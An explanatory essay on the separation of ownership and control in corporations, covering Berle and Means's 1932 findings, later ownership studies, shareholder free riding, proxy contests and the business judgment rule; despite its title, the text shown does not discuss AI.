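# Separation of Ownership and Control: From Berle and Means to Agency Costs, and What Carries Over to AI

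## What does it mean for ownership and control to be separate?

In many large companies, shareholders do not run the business, and its managers own very few of the shares. Lawyers and economists call this the separation of ownership and control. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made the phrase famous with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Much of company law and economics since then has dealt with how shareholders gain or lose from decisions that other people make.

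### The parts of a company

A company is legally a person. It can own buildings, borrow money and go to court in its own name. Means (1931) pointed out in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* that Henry Ford did not legally own any of the factories he could call his in everyday speech. The Ford Motor Company owned them, and Ford and his family owned all of its shares.

A share usually gives its holder a vote and a part of any profit the company pays out (the dividend). The holder can sell the share to anyone without asking the other shareholders, but cannot make the company buy it back. A public company's shares trade openly, usually on a stock exchange. Shareholders also have limited liability, so if the company fails, they lose at most what they put into the shares, and the company's creditors cannot take their houses. In an ordinary partnership, by contrast, each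 partner is personally liable for all the firm's debts. Limited liability is a large part of why someone can sensibly hold shares in fifty companies while knowing little about any of them.

In return for their money, shareholders get a residual claim, the right to what is left after everyone with a fixed claim has been paid. Suppose a company takes in $100 million in a year and owes $90 million of it to its workers, its suppliers and its bondholders, who have lent it money at a stated rate of interest. The residual is $10 million. If takings fall by 5 per cent and the bills stay the same, the residual falls by half. If takings fall by 15 per cent, there is no residual, and some creditors also go unpaid unless the company has reserves. In ordinary years, then, the quality of management mostly affects what shareholders get, which is the usual argument for giving them the votes.

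Shareholders elect a board of directors, normally at an annual meeting and with one vote per share. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the executives run the business day to day. Shareholders do not vote on decisions such as whether to build a new plant. Few of them attend the annual meeting in person, and most of those who vote do so by proxy, which authorises someone else to cast their votes.

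Proxy voting had a large effect on who held power in the companies that Means studied. A small shareholder could stay away, attend and vote, or sign a proxy. Attending made no difference to the result, so the shareholder could in effect only give up the vote or hand it to a committee that management had picked. The committee then elected the board. Where nobody held a large stake, managers could therefore name their own successors year after year. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope chooses the cardinals who elect his successor.

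### Interests, powers and actions

Economists before Means mostly worked with two roles, the owner and the manager. Means thought that the word "owner" covered both having an interest in a business, so that one gains when it does well, and having power over it. The same person usually had both, so nobody needed separate words.

Means illustrates the separation of ownership from control with a child who owns a business that a guardian looks after. The child has very important interests in the business but almost no power over it, while the guardian has great power over it but little interest in it. People naturally say that the child owns the business and the guardian controls it, and Means based his definitions on that usage. He defined ownership as having interests in an enterprise, control as having power over it, and management as acting for it. If the guardian hires someone to run the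 business, each of the three functions belongs to a different person.

An owner can do nothing and still be an owner, but it is hard to call someone a manager if they neither act nor are supposed to. An owner who hires a manager or gives one instructions is managing at that moment.

Control is harder to define, because almost everybody has some power over a company. The government can tax it, a bank can refuse it a loan, and even the office boy makes a few decisions. Means therefore reserved the word for the major powers and proposed a practical test, under which control lies with whoever has the actual power to choose the board of directors, or a majority of it. That power may come from owning votes, from a legal arrangement or from pressure. The test is imperfect, because a bank to which a company owes a great deal may dictate policy to the managers without choosing any directors. But it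 works for most companies, and "control" has this meaning in the rest of the report.

A family that owns every share and hires a professional chief executive has separated ownership from management but not from control, since it can replace the board, and through the board the chief executive, whenever it likes. In a company without any large shareholder, the executives may have both management and control, leaving the shareholders with little more than an interest in the company.

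Economists later described this relation more generally. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts with some freedom to decide. (Economists use "agent" more loosely than lawyers do.) Here the shareholders are usually the principal and the managers the agent, and the losses that arise because their interests differ are called agency costs. Means's child is also a principal, although the child never hired the guardian and cannot dismiss one. A principal is defined by having interests at stake and may have no power over the agent.

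### A matter of degree

Ownership and control can be separated slightly or almost completely. They were united at the Ford Motor Company, where one family had all the shares and Henry Ford could own, control and manage at once. If a single holder has 51 per cent of the shares instead of 100, little changes for that holder, who can still choose the board, but for the people with the other 49 per cent, ownership is almost completely separate from control.

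Legal devices can give someone control of a company with a much smaller stake. The most important among the very large companies of the 1920s was the pyramid. Someone who owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of company B, which owns just over half of company C, controls C after putting up only about an eighth of its share capital. The Van Sweringen brothers assembled a railroad system roughly this way, and by Means's estimate an investment of less than $20 million gave them control of eight major railroads with assets of over $2 billion. Issuing shares without votes is a more direct method. When the car maker Dodge Brothers sold shares to the public in 1925, four-fifths of its common stock (the ordinary shares) carried no vote for directors. The bankers Dillon Read paid less than $2.25 million for just over half of the voting fifth, which gave them legal control of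 a company worth $130 million.

Someone can also control a company without holding a majority of the votes. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and had dominated it for years. Then he fell out with its chairman, Colonel Stewart, and asked him to resign. Stewart refused and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next election. Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders himself, at considerable expense, to ask for their proxies. In March 1929 he won with 59 per cent of all outstanding votes, and Stewart left. Means took this case to mark roughly the border between control by a large minority holder and control by the managers. He doubted whether a man with less money and a less famous name could have won with the same stake.

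The Pennsylvania Railroad was an extreme case. A committee of Congress traced its shares through the brokers to the real owners and found that at the end of 1929 the largest holder had 0.34 per cent and the twenty largest together had 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held even 0.1 per cent. Nobody owned enough shares to choose the board, so the people who ran the proxy committee chose it. Means put 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies in this class, though he warned that many of his classifications were careful guesses and that insiders themselves often did not know who was in control.

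*The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* (Bratton, 2020) recounts a 1982 conference exchange about whether the separation of ownership and control was unique to the modern corporation. Robert Hessen, a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, argued that it was not, because large partnerships had also left the running of the firm to a few delegated managers. In his view, Berle and Means had described a difference of degree, not of kind. Means, who was present, replied that he and Berle had never claimed that the basic nature of business organisations had changed. He said they had asked whether policies from an age of small firms would still work when giant firms with scattered owners did much of the producing.

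That reply is hard to reconcile with his own 1931 article, where he called the change almost as revolutionary as the industrial revolution. Hessen seems to be right that the difference is one of degree, but that doesn't make the degree unimportant. Unlike a holder of ten Pennsylvania Railroad shares, a dissatisfied partner in a firm of twenty knows the other nineteen and can usually ask for his capital back.

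### Doubts before 1932

Adam Smith raised the basic worry in 1784. The joint-stock companies he knew were mostly chartered trading companies, such as the Royal African Company and the South Sea Company. Because their directors managed other people's money, he wrote, one could not expect them to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" that partners gave to their own. He compared them to a rich man's stewards, who think attention to small sums is beneath their master's dignity, and concluded that "negligence and profusion" would always prevail, more or less. Most shareholders, he added, did not claim to understand the business and were content to take whatever half-yearly dividend the directors saw fit to pay.

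As evidence, Smith pointed out that such companies could seldom compete with private traders without a monopoly, and often failed even with one. The Royal African Company collapsed in debt after it lost its exclusive privilege. But it also had forts and garrisons to maintain, so its failure can't be confidently attributed to inattentive directors. Despite his famous criticism of joint-stock directors, Smith thought they were better placed to look after forts than the heads of the older "regulated" companies, whose members each traded on their own account. He reasoned that a joint-stock director had no private trade to favour, and that his own interest lay in the prosperity of the whole company.

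In *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904), the American economist and social critic Thorstein Veblen had already described a "somewhat thoroughgoing separation" between the management and the ownership of industrial equipment, but he had different owners in mind than Means did. Veblen meant chiefly the holders of bonds and of preferred stock (shares that pay a stated dividend and usually carry little or no say), whose money had in effect paid for the equipment. In his account, the holders of common stock were in charge, whereas Means argued a generation later that common stockholders had lost their power.

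Veblen also described a way for managers to profit at the company's expense. A manager knows what the company can earn, while outside investors have to guess. He can sell shares when they guess too high and buy when they guess too low. He can also profit by making their guesses worse with partial or misleading information, and sometimes even by running the company badly for a while to buy shares cheaply. Veblen said that instances were abundant, above all in the railroads, but he mostly asserted this rather than counting cases. Still, his mechanism is more exact than the carelessness Smith saw in directors, because it shows how managers can harm the company by attending to their own trading profits.

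William Z. Ripley, an economist at Harvard, brought the subject to a wide public in the 1920s. He objected most to shares without votes. In one of his cases, an artificial-silk company sold 598,000 voteless shares to the public and kept all the votes in the remaining 2,000. Time magazine reported that he also scolded companies for concealing their affairs from ordinary stockholders and wanted full public accounts of their income, property and inventories. His articles reached the White House, and according to Coolidge (1926), in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, Ripley himself did not think that federal legislation could do anything about these practices, because companies acted under state laws.

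### Many owners, and owners who are not experts

Smith, Veblen and Ripley each complained about a mixture of two problems. The first is that there are many owners, so no single owner has enough votes to choose a board. The second is that owners are not experts, so even with the votes they might not know whom to choose or what to tell the board to do.

Veblen emphasized owners' ignorance of production. In *Absentee Ownership* (1923), he described the corporation as a purely financial body that has to hire technical experts to do its actual work. His earlier book, *The Engineers and the Price System*, went further and argued that businessmen as a class could not judge production at all, because they had learned to see it only in terms of profit and loss. His main evidence was the poor record of the businessmen who directed American industry during the First World War, but he admitted that output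 per worker had risen under them. That admission makes the claim about businessmen doubtful, though it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that someone can hold shares in a railroad without knowing how to run trains.

An owner can lack the power to choose who is in control without lacking the knowledge to judge their work, and vice versa. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929, with 0.34 per cent of the stock, was a provident and loan association of the railroad's own employees. Some of its members presumably knew the railroad as well as any director did, but they had no prospect of choosing one. A child whose property is managed by a guardian has the opposite problem. On coming of age, the heir can dismiss the guardian immediately, but may have no idea whether last year's loss came from bad management or bad luck. Pooling votes with other shareholders would help the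 railroad's employees, but the heir already has every vote and instead needs a way to judge the guardian's work.

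## What did Berle and Means find, and has it held up?

Many Americans noticed during the 1920s that share ownership was spreading, but hardly anybody had examined the large companies one by one to find out who controlled them before Means did. His 1931 article classified the 200 largest American nonfinancial companies by who controlled them at the end of 1929, and the book he published with Berle a year later drew heavily on it.

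The list contained 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies. Their gross assets came to $81.2 billion, or 47.7 per cent of Means's estimate for all non-financial corporations. Two years earlier the 200 largest had 44.0 per cent. According to Bratton, the book projected that 200 corporations would carry on 70 per cent of economic activity by 1950 if the trend continued. Most readers remembered the separation of ownership and control, but Bratton reports that Means said in 1982 that this concentration was a far bigger problem.

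### Five types of control

Means asked who could actually choose each company's board. He called a company private if a compact group seemed to own 80 per cent or more of the shares, and majority-owned if the public held more than 20 but less than 50 per cent.

His class of "control through a legal device" covered more than pyramids and voteless shares. In 1929 the utility company Cities Service sold a million preferred shares with a face value of $1 each to the firm of H. L. Doherty. Each carried one vote, while a common share carried a twentieth of a vote. This gave Doherty 27 per cent of the votes, which was enough for practical control of about $1 billion of assets because the other shares were spread among hundreds of thousands of people. Another device was the voting trust, in which shareholders hand their shares to trustees and receive certificates that entitle them to dividends but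 not votes. The trust agreement at the Interborough Rapid Transit Company ran for five years, but the trustees could renew it five times without asking the certificate holders, so they could keep control for thirty years.

Minority control, like Rockefeller's at Standard Oil of Indiana, required a holder who could attract enough proxies from the scattered shareholders, and no rival with a block large enough to do the same. Means set the lower limit at a stake of roughly 20 per cent, with a few exceptions. If the largest stake was between 5 and 20 per cent, he usually classified the company as jointly controlled by the stake's holder and the managers. The remaining companies were under management control, and he knew of no dominant stake above 5 per cent in any of them.

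Large companies often held big blocks of each other's shares, which complicates the totals. Suppose railroad A owns 30 per cent of railroad B, and A's own shares are so scattered that its managers pick their own board. Means classed B's immediate control as minority control but its ultimate control as management control, since A's managers had the last word. His main figures are for ultimate control:

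| Type of ultimate control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority | 23% | 14% |
| Majority ownership | 5% | 2% |
| Private ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In receivership | 1% | negligible |

Management control was most common among the biggest of these companies, so it accounted for a larger share of the wealth than of the companies. Including control through legal devices, people with little ownership controlled 65 per cent of the companies and 80 per cent of the wealth. Means found control without important ownership in 80 per cent of the railroads and 74 per cent of the utilities, but in only 54 per cent of the industrial companies.

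### A scattered railroad and a pyramid of railroads

The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad had 0.34 per cent of the stock. Only 236 holders had more than 500 shares each, and together they had less than 5 per cent of the 11.5 million shares outstanding. The twenty largest holders were unlikely to act as a group, since they included two insurance companies, an educational charity, several estates and an individual, Mrs. Woodward of LeRoy, New York.

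The twenty largest holders of record had 3.6 per cent of the shares. That figure fell to 2.7 per cent when the congressional investigators traced the real owners, because the shares in a broker's account usually belong to many customers. Nobody had traced the real owners of shares in the telephone company AT&T or in United States Steel, where the twenty largest holders of record had 4.6 and 6.4 per cent. Means thought tracing would probably lower those figures too.

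The Van Sweringen brothers, by contrast, clearly controlled their railroads. Their money made up 51 per cent of the capital of the General Securities Corporation, near the top of their pyramid. Further down, it made up 8 per cent of the capital of the Alleghany Corporation and 4 per cent of that of the Chesapeake Corporation. It was less than 1 per cent of the capital of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, which ran trains, and a quarter of 1 per cent of that of the Hocking Valley Railway, a subsidiary. If the brothers had wasted a million dollars at the Hocking Valley, they would have lost only about $2,500 of it as investors.

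The people in charge of both systems had little of their own money at stake, but the Pennsylvania's managers were less secure. They depended on proxies, and shareholders could in principle revolt. In 1929 a minority group threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whom it accused of trying to turn the customers into vegetarians. A revolt of that kind could not have removed the Van Sweringens from most of their companies, because they held legal majorities there. (Alleghany was an exception, since they controlled it with a large minority stake.)

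Berle and Means's favourite example, AT&T, also wasn't typical. By 1932 it had well over 400,000 shareholders, up from about 7,000 in 1900. Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, point out that few other firms had so many shareholders or so few large ones, and that many American firms kept substantial family ownership.

### How good was the evidence?

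Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For others he used newspapers, and for some he had only "street knowledge", the common opinion of Wall Street.

Means applied the method more carefully to United States Rubber. A newspaper reported in 1928 that the Du Pont interests had bought an important stake. Later reports said that they had put their shares into a new holding company, and a Du Pont director became president of United States Rubber. One paper put the family's stake at 14 per cent. The holding company's capital was too small for it to own a majority, and there were 26,057 stockholders, so Means concluded that the Du Ponts had minority control. This is plausible, although 14 per cent is below his threshold of roughly 20 per cent.

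Means could check one part of the work, the railroads, against official data. He had classified the largest companies of 1927 by his own methods before Congress published its railroad study, and the comparison showed almost no mistakes. That is good evidence that the railroads were classified accurately, but he considered the classifications of industrial companies the least accurate, and those companies made up more than half of the list.

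The company-law scholar Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, found a more serious weakness. Berle and Means classed 88 companies as management-controlled, but had direct evidence for only 21 of them that no large shareholder existed. For the rest, they either presumed that managers were in control because the facts were doubtful, or traced control to the managers of a corporate shareholder.

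The tracing is a defensible way to judge whether the people in control own much of what they control, since railroad A's managers own little of railroad B. But it is misleading about whether B's own managers can do as they like, because B has a 30 per cent shareholder who can replace them. Later writers who cite the 44 per cent as the share of large companies whose managers answered to nobody are claiming more than Means's method supports.

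### The same giants, counted again

Better data became available from 1935, when federal rules began requiring companies listed on an exchange to disclose the shares held by their directors, their officers and anyone with 10 per cent or more. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) surveys the studies that followed. In one, the economist Robert Gordon looked up 155 of the 200 companies and found that all these holders together had 18 per cent of the shares on average, and less than 10 per cent in 86 of the companies. He concluded that the separation had gone far.

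The largest inquiry came from the Temporary National Economic Committee (TNEC), which Congress and President Roosevelt had set up to investigate concentrated economic power. It had legal powers to gather data and sought the holdings of the twenty largest shareholders in each of the 200 largest non-financial corporations of the late 1930s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff prepared the report, published it as *The Distribution of Ownership in the 200 Largest Non-Financial Corporations* (1940). *Time* magazine compared it with a recent exposé, *America's 60 Families*, and noted that the report had cut the list of families to thirteen.

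The committee found a centre of control in all but 61 of the 200 companies. It classed 77 as controlled by families, 56 by other corporations and 6 by both. These figures don't clearly refute Means, because the committee used a looser idea of control. It counted a dominant group as in control even without a substantial stake, if the group had people in management and the other shares were widely scattered. When the controlling shareholder was a corporation, the committee also stopped there, whereas Means would have asked who controlled that corporation.

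In 1945 Gordon reexamined the committee's figures. He removed 24 companies, nearly all because another corporation owned a majority of their shares, which left 176. The committee had found a dominant group in 118 of these, but in 60 of the 118 the group held less than 30 per cent, and in 33 of those 60 two or more families or corporations shared the stake. Gordon concluded that in probably less than a third of the 176 companies, a small, compact group held control through its own shares. Depending on the reading, then, the same shareholder lists show ownership control in about 70 per cent of large companies or in under a third. The result depends heavily on whether two families with 12 per cent each count as one owner, and the lists don't show whether they voted together.

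The economist Robert Larner repeated Means's exercise on the 200 largest non-financial companies of 1963. He lowered the threshold for minority control from 20 to 10 per cent, which should have made controlling owners easier to find. He still found no base of control outside management in 169 companies, or 85 per cent. Minority control had fallen from 23 per cent of the companies to 9, and control by legal device from 21 per cent to 4. In a longer list of 500 companies, 75 per cent were under management control.

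Because Larner's cut-off was stricter, it can't explain the rise since 1929. His sources may explain some of it. He relied mostly on company filings that had to name an outside shareholder only if the holding was 10 per cent or more, a threshold the SEC didn't lower to 5 per cent until 1977. Three cousins who were not directors could each have held 8 per cent without appearing in the filings. Still, ownership probably did become more dispersed between 1929 and 1963, given how steeply Larner's figures for large blocks and pyramids fell.

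### Zeitlin's objection

Other studies of large companies in the 1960s got very different answers. Three of those that Cheffins and Bank collected used samples from 1965. John Palmer studied 488 of the 500 largest industrial companies, required a 10 per cent stake for owner control, and found 67 per cent under management control. Jean-Marie Chevalier studied the 200 largest manufacturers, required a 5 per cent stake and a seat on the board, and found 40 per cent. Philip Burch searched the financial press for families with a 5 per cent stake and someone on the board, and classed 41 per cent of the 300 largest industrial companies as probably under management control.

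The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin argued in 1974 that these discrepancies undermined the whole idea of a separation of ownership and control, which he wrote might be one of those "pseudofacts" that sciences accept for a time and are burdened by. He was right that economists had been citing the finding with more confidence than the evidence allowed. But disagreement among the studies doesn't show that owners were in control. Cheffins and Bank reply that nearly all the studies that found widespread owner control had used a 5 per cent line. They think a 10 per cent line would probably have shown managers in control of most companies, though they admit this is speculation.

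Their reply is incomplete, because the cut-off alone cannot explain why the estimates differ so much. Edward Herman also used a 5 per cent cut-off and classed 83 per cent of the 200 largest non-financial companies of 1974 as management-controlled. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb used the same cut-off on a sample from 1970 and classed only 15 per cent that way. Their sample left out utilities and transport companies. Pedersen and Tabb also counted any single party with 5 per cent as being in control, and classed a company as under insider control if its managers together held that much. Herman looked for a group that actually used its stake to control the company.

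Banks were a large part of this disagreement. American banks could hardly own company shares themselves, but their trust departments held and voted shares for customers. In 1968 a congressional subcommittee surveyed 49 large banks and found that in nearly a third of 650 big companies, one of the banks held 5 per cent or more. Some writers concluded that bankers now ran American industry. Even David Kotz, who argued for that view at length, found bank control in only 52 of the 200 largest companies, and his critics noted that trust departments usually sold their shares in a badly run company instead of challenging its executives. Many trust departments also had internal rules against holding more than 10 per cent of a company. By 1998 they held 3.5 per cent of all American shares, down from 10.5 per cent in 1969. A bank that holds 6 per cent of a company and always signs management's proxy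 counts as a large shareholder in the data, but it does not have control in Means's sense.

### Other countries

American researchers long treated dispersed share ownership as the normal end point of business growth. They thought a firm that needed a great deal of capital and skilled managers must eventually outgrow its founding family. In 1999 Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer compared large companies around the world, and Cheffins cites their study, among others, as evidence that a dominant shareholder is the global norm. But in their American sample, 16 of the 20 largest firms had no shareholder with even 10 per cent.

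Later studies also found that concentrated ownership is common. One covered public companies in 85 countries as of 2012 and found that the largest shareholder held 31.5 per cent on average. Another, using data for 2016, found that 85 of the 100 largest American public companies had no shareholder with at least 25 per cent, but that most large public companies lacked one in only 3 of 16 continental European countries. So Berle and Means were wrong if they thought, as their book suggests, that dispersed ownership is inherent in the corporate system, because large companies in much of the world have grown without it.

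It is less clear when the United States became unusual. The historian Leslie Hannah argued that in 1900 ownership and control were already substantially separate in London, while personal capitalism still prevailed in New York. Cheffins and Bank answer that, by Herman's figures, only five of 40 of the largest American companies had a majority owner around 1900. They add that 14 of the 15 largest British industrial companies still had a large shareholder in 1912. These figures show that Hannah overstated the contrast, but they don't show that managers controlled large American companies by 1900, because bankers and speculators dominated some of Herman's companies that had no majority owner.

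### Is dispersed ownership an American myth?

The finance scholar Clifford Holderness made the most direct recent challenge, calling diffuse ownership in the United States a myth. He drew a random sample of 375 companies from the American stock exchanges for 1995 and collected their shareholdings by hand from official filings. He found that 96 per cent had a blockholder, meaning someone with at least 5 per cent of the shares. In those companies, the largest block averaged 26 per cent. All blockholders together held 39 per cent on average, and families were the largest holders in just over half of the companies that had a blockholder.

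The first of Cheffins and Bank's two objections is that Berle and Means wrote about very large companies, while Holderness sampled companies of every size. Small listed companies often still have their founder as a large shareholder. The objection is strong because the companies in the S&P 500, an index of very large firms, made up about three-quarters of the market's value, though they were just over a tenth of listed American companies.

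Their other objection is that Holderness found too many blockholders even for a sample of companies of all sizes. Marco Becht, using a commercial database for 1997, found that 49 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange and 42 per cent on Nasdaq had no 5 per cent holder. Yoser Gadhoum, Larry Lang and Leslie Young, using another database for about the same time, also found many companies without large holders. Cheffins and Bank treat the two studies as support for each other, but Becht's figures imply that about 58 per cent of companies had no 10 per cent holder, while Gadhoum, Lang and Young found 40 per cent. A gap that wide in roughly the same market suggests that at least one database missed many shareholders, which is a reason to take Holderness's hand-collected figures seriously.

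Cheffins and Bank also use the weights that the index company S&P gave to medium-sized and small companies in 2004. S&P reduced a company's weight if insiders, other corporations or governments held more than 10 per cent of its shares. It did this for only 30 per cent of the medium-sized companies and 36 per cent of the small ones. But these indices admitted only companies with at least half of their shares in public hands, which excluded the firms with the largest blocks, and S&P ignored the holdings of institutional investors. Both rules bias the comparison towards finding dispersed ownership.

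Holderness is probably closer to the truth than his critics about listed companies in general. But Berle and Means wrote about the very largest companies, and most studies since the 1960s have found that the typical company of that size has no dominant shareholder, if "dominant" means holding well above 5 per cent. The threshold matters because 78 per cent of the companies that Shleifer and Robert Vishny could study, from the 500 largest industrial companies of 1980, had a shareholder with at least 5 per cent.

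### What the cut-off does

The effect of the cut-off is easiest to see when the data stay the same and only the line moves. The figures below are the percentages of American companies without any holder above the line in the mid-1990s:

| Companies | No holder of 5% or more | No holder of 10% or more | No holder of 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange (Becht) | 49% | 68% | – |
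| Nasdaq (Becht) | 42% | 54% | – |
| All sizes (Gadhoum, Lang and Young) | – | 40% | 72% |
| The 500 largest (Gadhoum, Lang and Young) | – | 61% | 86% |

By Gadhoum and her colleagues' count, a majority of American public companies have a large owner if the threshold is 10 per cent, but nearly three-quarters have none if it is 20 per cent, roughly the threshold Means used.

No ownership cut-off is correct in itself, because the control a stake gives depends on how many other votes its holder needs. Suppose that holders of three-quarters of the shares vote. Someone with 20 per cent of all shares then needs about 32 per cent of the other votes cast to win. Someone with 10 per cent needs about 42 per cent, and someone with 5 per cent needs about 46 per cent, only slightly less than the half needed by someone with no shares. These numbers assume that all the other shareholders are small, and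 a holder with 20 per cent may have no control if a rival also has 20 per cent.

A shareholder can own 5 per cent of a company, more than any other individual, and still have little influence over it. The financier Clarence Mackay bought about that much of AT&T between 1905 and 1907, four times as much as the next largest individual owner. He asked for a seat on the board, observing that none of the eighteen directors owned more than 2,000 shares. AT&T's president refused on the ground that no particular stock interest should have its own representative. As Lipartito and Morii recount, the directors were able to refuse because they voted 36 per cent of the stock through a trust agreement and held further votes by proxy. A study that used 5 per cent ownership as its only test of control would have wrongly classified AT&T as controlled by Mackay.

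### Founders with extra votes, and very large institutions

Some companies are still controlled through legal devices, such as special classes of shares. A 2016 study reported by Cheffins looked for controlled companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. It counted a company as controlled if one holder or a cohesive group had at least 30 per cent of the votes, or if a special class of shares gave someone control. It found 105 such companies, or 7 per cent. Of these, 27 qualified through the 30 per cent test and 78, one fewer than in 2012, through a special class of shares.

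Some of the companies whose shares carry unequal voting rights are very large. Facebook went public in 2012 with a share structure that left Mark Zuckerberg in control. In 2017 Snap sold the public shares with no votes at all, much as Dodge Brothers had done in 1925. Cheffins notes that more technology companies backed by venture capital adopted unequal votes in 2017 and 2018. Companies with unequal votes made up about 5 per cent of the index in 2016, so they were still much rarer than legal devices had been among Means's 200 companies.

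Institutional investors, such as pension funds, mutual funds and insurance companies, invest other people's savings, and they have changed the pattern of ownership more. Individuals directly held most American shares in the 1950s and 1960s, but 46 per cent in 2000 and 36 per cent in 2008. The proportion of public companies in which at least one institution held 10 per cent or more rose from 12 per cent in 1980 to 30 per cent in 2008.

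Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst found that in 2016 the five largest institutional shareholders held, on average, 21 per cent of the shares in each of the 20 largest American corporations without a controlling shareholder. The twenty largest institutions held 33 per cent and the fifty largest held 44 per cent. At the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929, the twenty largest holders of any kind had 2.7 per cent. Index funds, which buy the shares in a stock-market index instead of choosing among companies, have added to this concentration. Because each fund owns shares in nearly every company in its index, a few big index-fund managers can be among the largest shareholders of hundreds of companies.

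Bebchuk and his colleagues concluded that ownership is now more concentrated than Berle and Means described. Cheffins objects that this conclusion comes from comparing only companies without a controlling shareholder, which were a minority in 1929 but are the great majority now. He thinks a comparison of all large companies would show that ownership is more dispersed today. Both claims can be true, because fewer companies have a controlling shareholder than in 1929, but in those without one, the largest shareholders have much bigger stakes than they used to.

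Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon remarked that the representatives of institutions with effective control of many large corporations could fit around a boardroom table. Cheffins doubts that this concentration has ended the separation of ownership and control, because the institutions seldom use their votes to direct managers. The institutions also differ from owners like the Ford family because most of the gains and losses on their shares go to the people whose savings they invest. Those people usually neither choose the companies nor cast the votes.

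## Why can't many small owners direct their managers?

Shareholders who together hold most of the votes can replace the board of almost any company, even if each owns only a few shares, but they rarely do. Someone has to find out what is going wrong, propose other directors and persuade thousands of strangers to vote for them, which takes far more time and money than casting a vote. Managers already have a system for collecting votes. Shareholders who dislike a particular decision usually have no legal power to overrule it themselves.

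### The managers' proxy machine

Where nobody holds a large stake, managers can keep choosing the next board through their proxy committee until somebody sends out a rival proxy form, which is expensive. Means pointed out that the people in control can charge their campaign costs to the company. Challengers pay for their own lawyers, letters and publicity, and as shareholders they also bear part of the managers' costs. They can usually get the company to repay them if they win the board, but not if they lose. Since 2022, American rules have put both sides' candidates on one voting card, so shareholders can pick some from each. This helps challengers who want only one or two seats, but they must still solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes.

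Managers can also change the structure of the company to keep a rival out. In the 1920s, the managers of the Consolidated Gas, Electric Light & Power Company of Baltimore felt threatened by a growing minority shareholder, so they organised a voting trust. They broke up the minority holding and ended the trust after a year, when they no longer needed it. The managers of Youngstown Sheet & Tube, facing a group under the financier Cyrus Eaton, tried to merge their company into Bethlehem Steel. Means thought most of them would have kept their jobs after the merger, which was unlikely under Eaton.

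### Why each owner waits for the others

Suppose that a campaign to replace a poor board costs $1 million and is certain to raise the company's value by $50 million. The shareholders as a group would gain far more than they spent. But a holder with 0.34 per cent, the largest stake in the Pennsylvania Railroad, would gain only $170,000, and would lose $830,000 by paying for the campaign alone. A single holder profits from paying only if their part of the gain is larger than the cost, which here requires a stake of more than 2 per cent. Anyone with less does better to wait and hope that somebody else will pay, which economists call free riding.

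Large shareholders could profit by splitting the cost of a campaign, but each would do better if the others paid. The railroad's twenty largest holders together owned 2.7 per cent, so the campaign would bring them $1.35 million, more than it cost. If the largest holder dropped out, the other nineteen would have 2.36 per cent and gain $1.18 million, which would still justify going ahead, and the largest would get $170,000 without paying anything. But if the second and third largest holders dropped out for the same reason, the remaining seventeen would have 1.97 per cent and would lose money on the campaign. All twenty might therefore do nothing, even if they knew exactly what was wrong with the board.

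Real campaigns can also fail. If the challenger has an even chance of winning, the expected gain halves and the break-even stake doubles to 4 per cent. If the company repays challengers who win, the break-even stake falls back to about 2 per cent, because only a losing challenger pays the whole cost.

### Selling instead

A dissatisfied shareholder can also sell, which is quick and requires no one else's agreement. Fund managers call this the Wall Street Rule. Gilson and Gordon, in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (2013), recall Robert Pozen, then a senior executive at the fund company Fidelity, explaining it at a conference on getting institutional investors to be more active. He said that if Fidelity held shares in a badly managed company, its portfolio manager had made a mistake, and the important thing was not to make the mistake in the first place.

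If other investors already know that the managers are poor, the share price reflects it, and a shareholder who sells avoids only further losses. Even so, a small holder who sells at a somewhat low price is better off than one who pays for a million-dollar campaign. But selling does not improve how the company is run, since the buyer has just as little reason to fight the managers. The shareholders who studied the company closely enough to see the problem early are probably among the first to sell.

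*The Economics of Investor Engagement* (2026) cites a 2016 survey of large institutional investors by McCahery, Sautner and Starks, in which 63 per cent discussed matters with management, 53 per cent voted against management, and nearly half exited by selling their shares. Enough selling may lower the share price and attract a takeover bidder, but then the bidder, rather than the sellers, confronts the managers.

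### What shareholders may not decide

Even a majority of shareholders acting together can't simply give the managers orders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors. They also vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, but the board has to act first on most of these.

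In the 1906 English case *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame*, holders of about 55 per cent of the votes passed a resolution telling the directors to sell the company's business. The directors thought the sale was a bad idea and refused. The Court of Appeal sided with them because the company's articles put the directors in charge of management and let shareholders override them only by a three-quarters majority. With enough votes, the shareholders could also have changed the articles, but a bare majority was not enough for either.

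Courts also seldom ask whether a business decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, American judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would serve the company. A shareholder who sues has to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that a director stood to gain personally.

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a minority shareholder in the Chicago Cubs complained that the club was losing money because it would not install lights for night games, although every other major-league club had them. According to his complaint, Philip Wrigley, the club's president and majority owner, thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. It did not decide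 whether lights would have been profitable.

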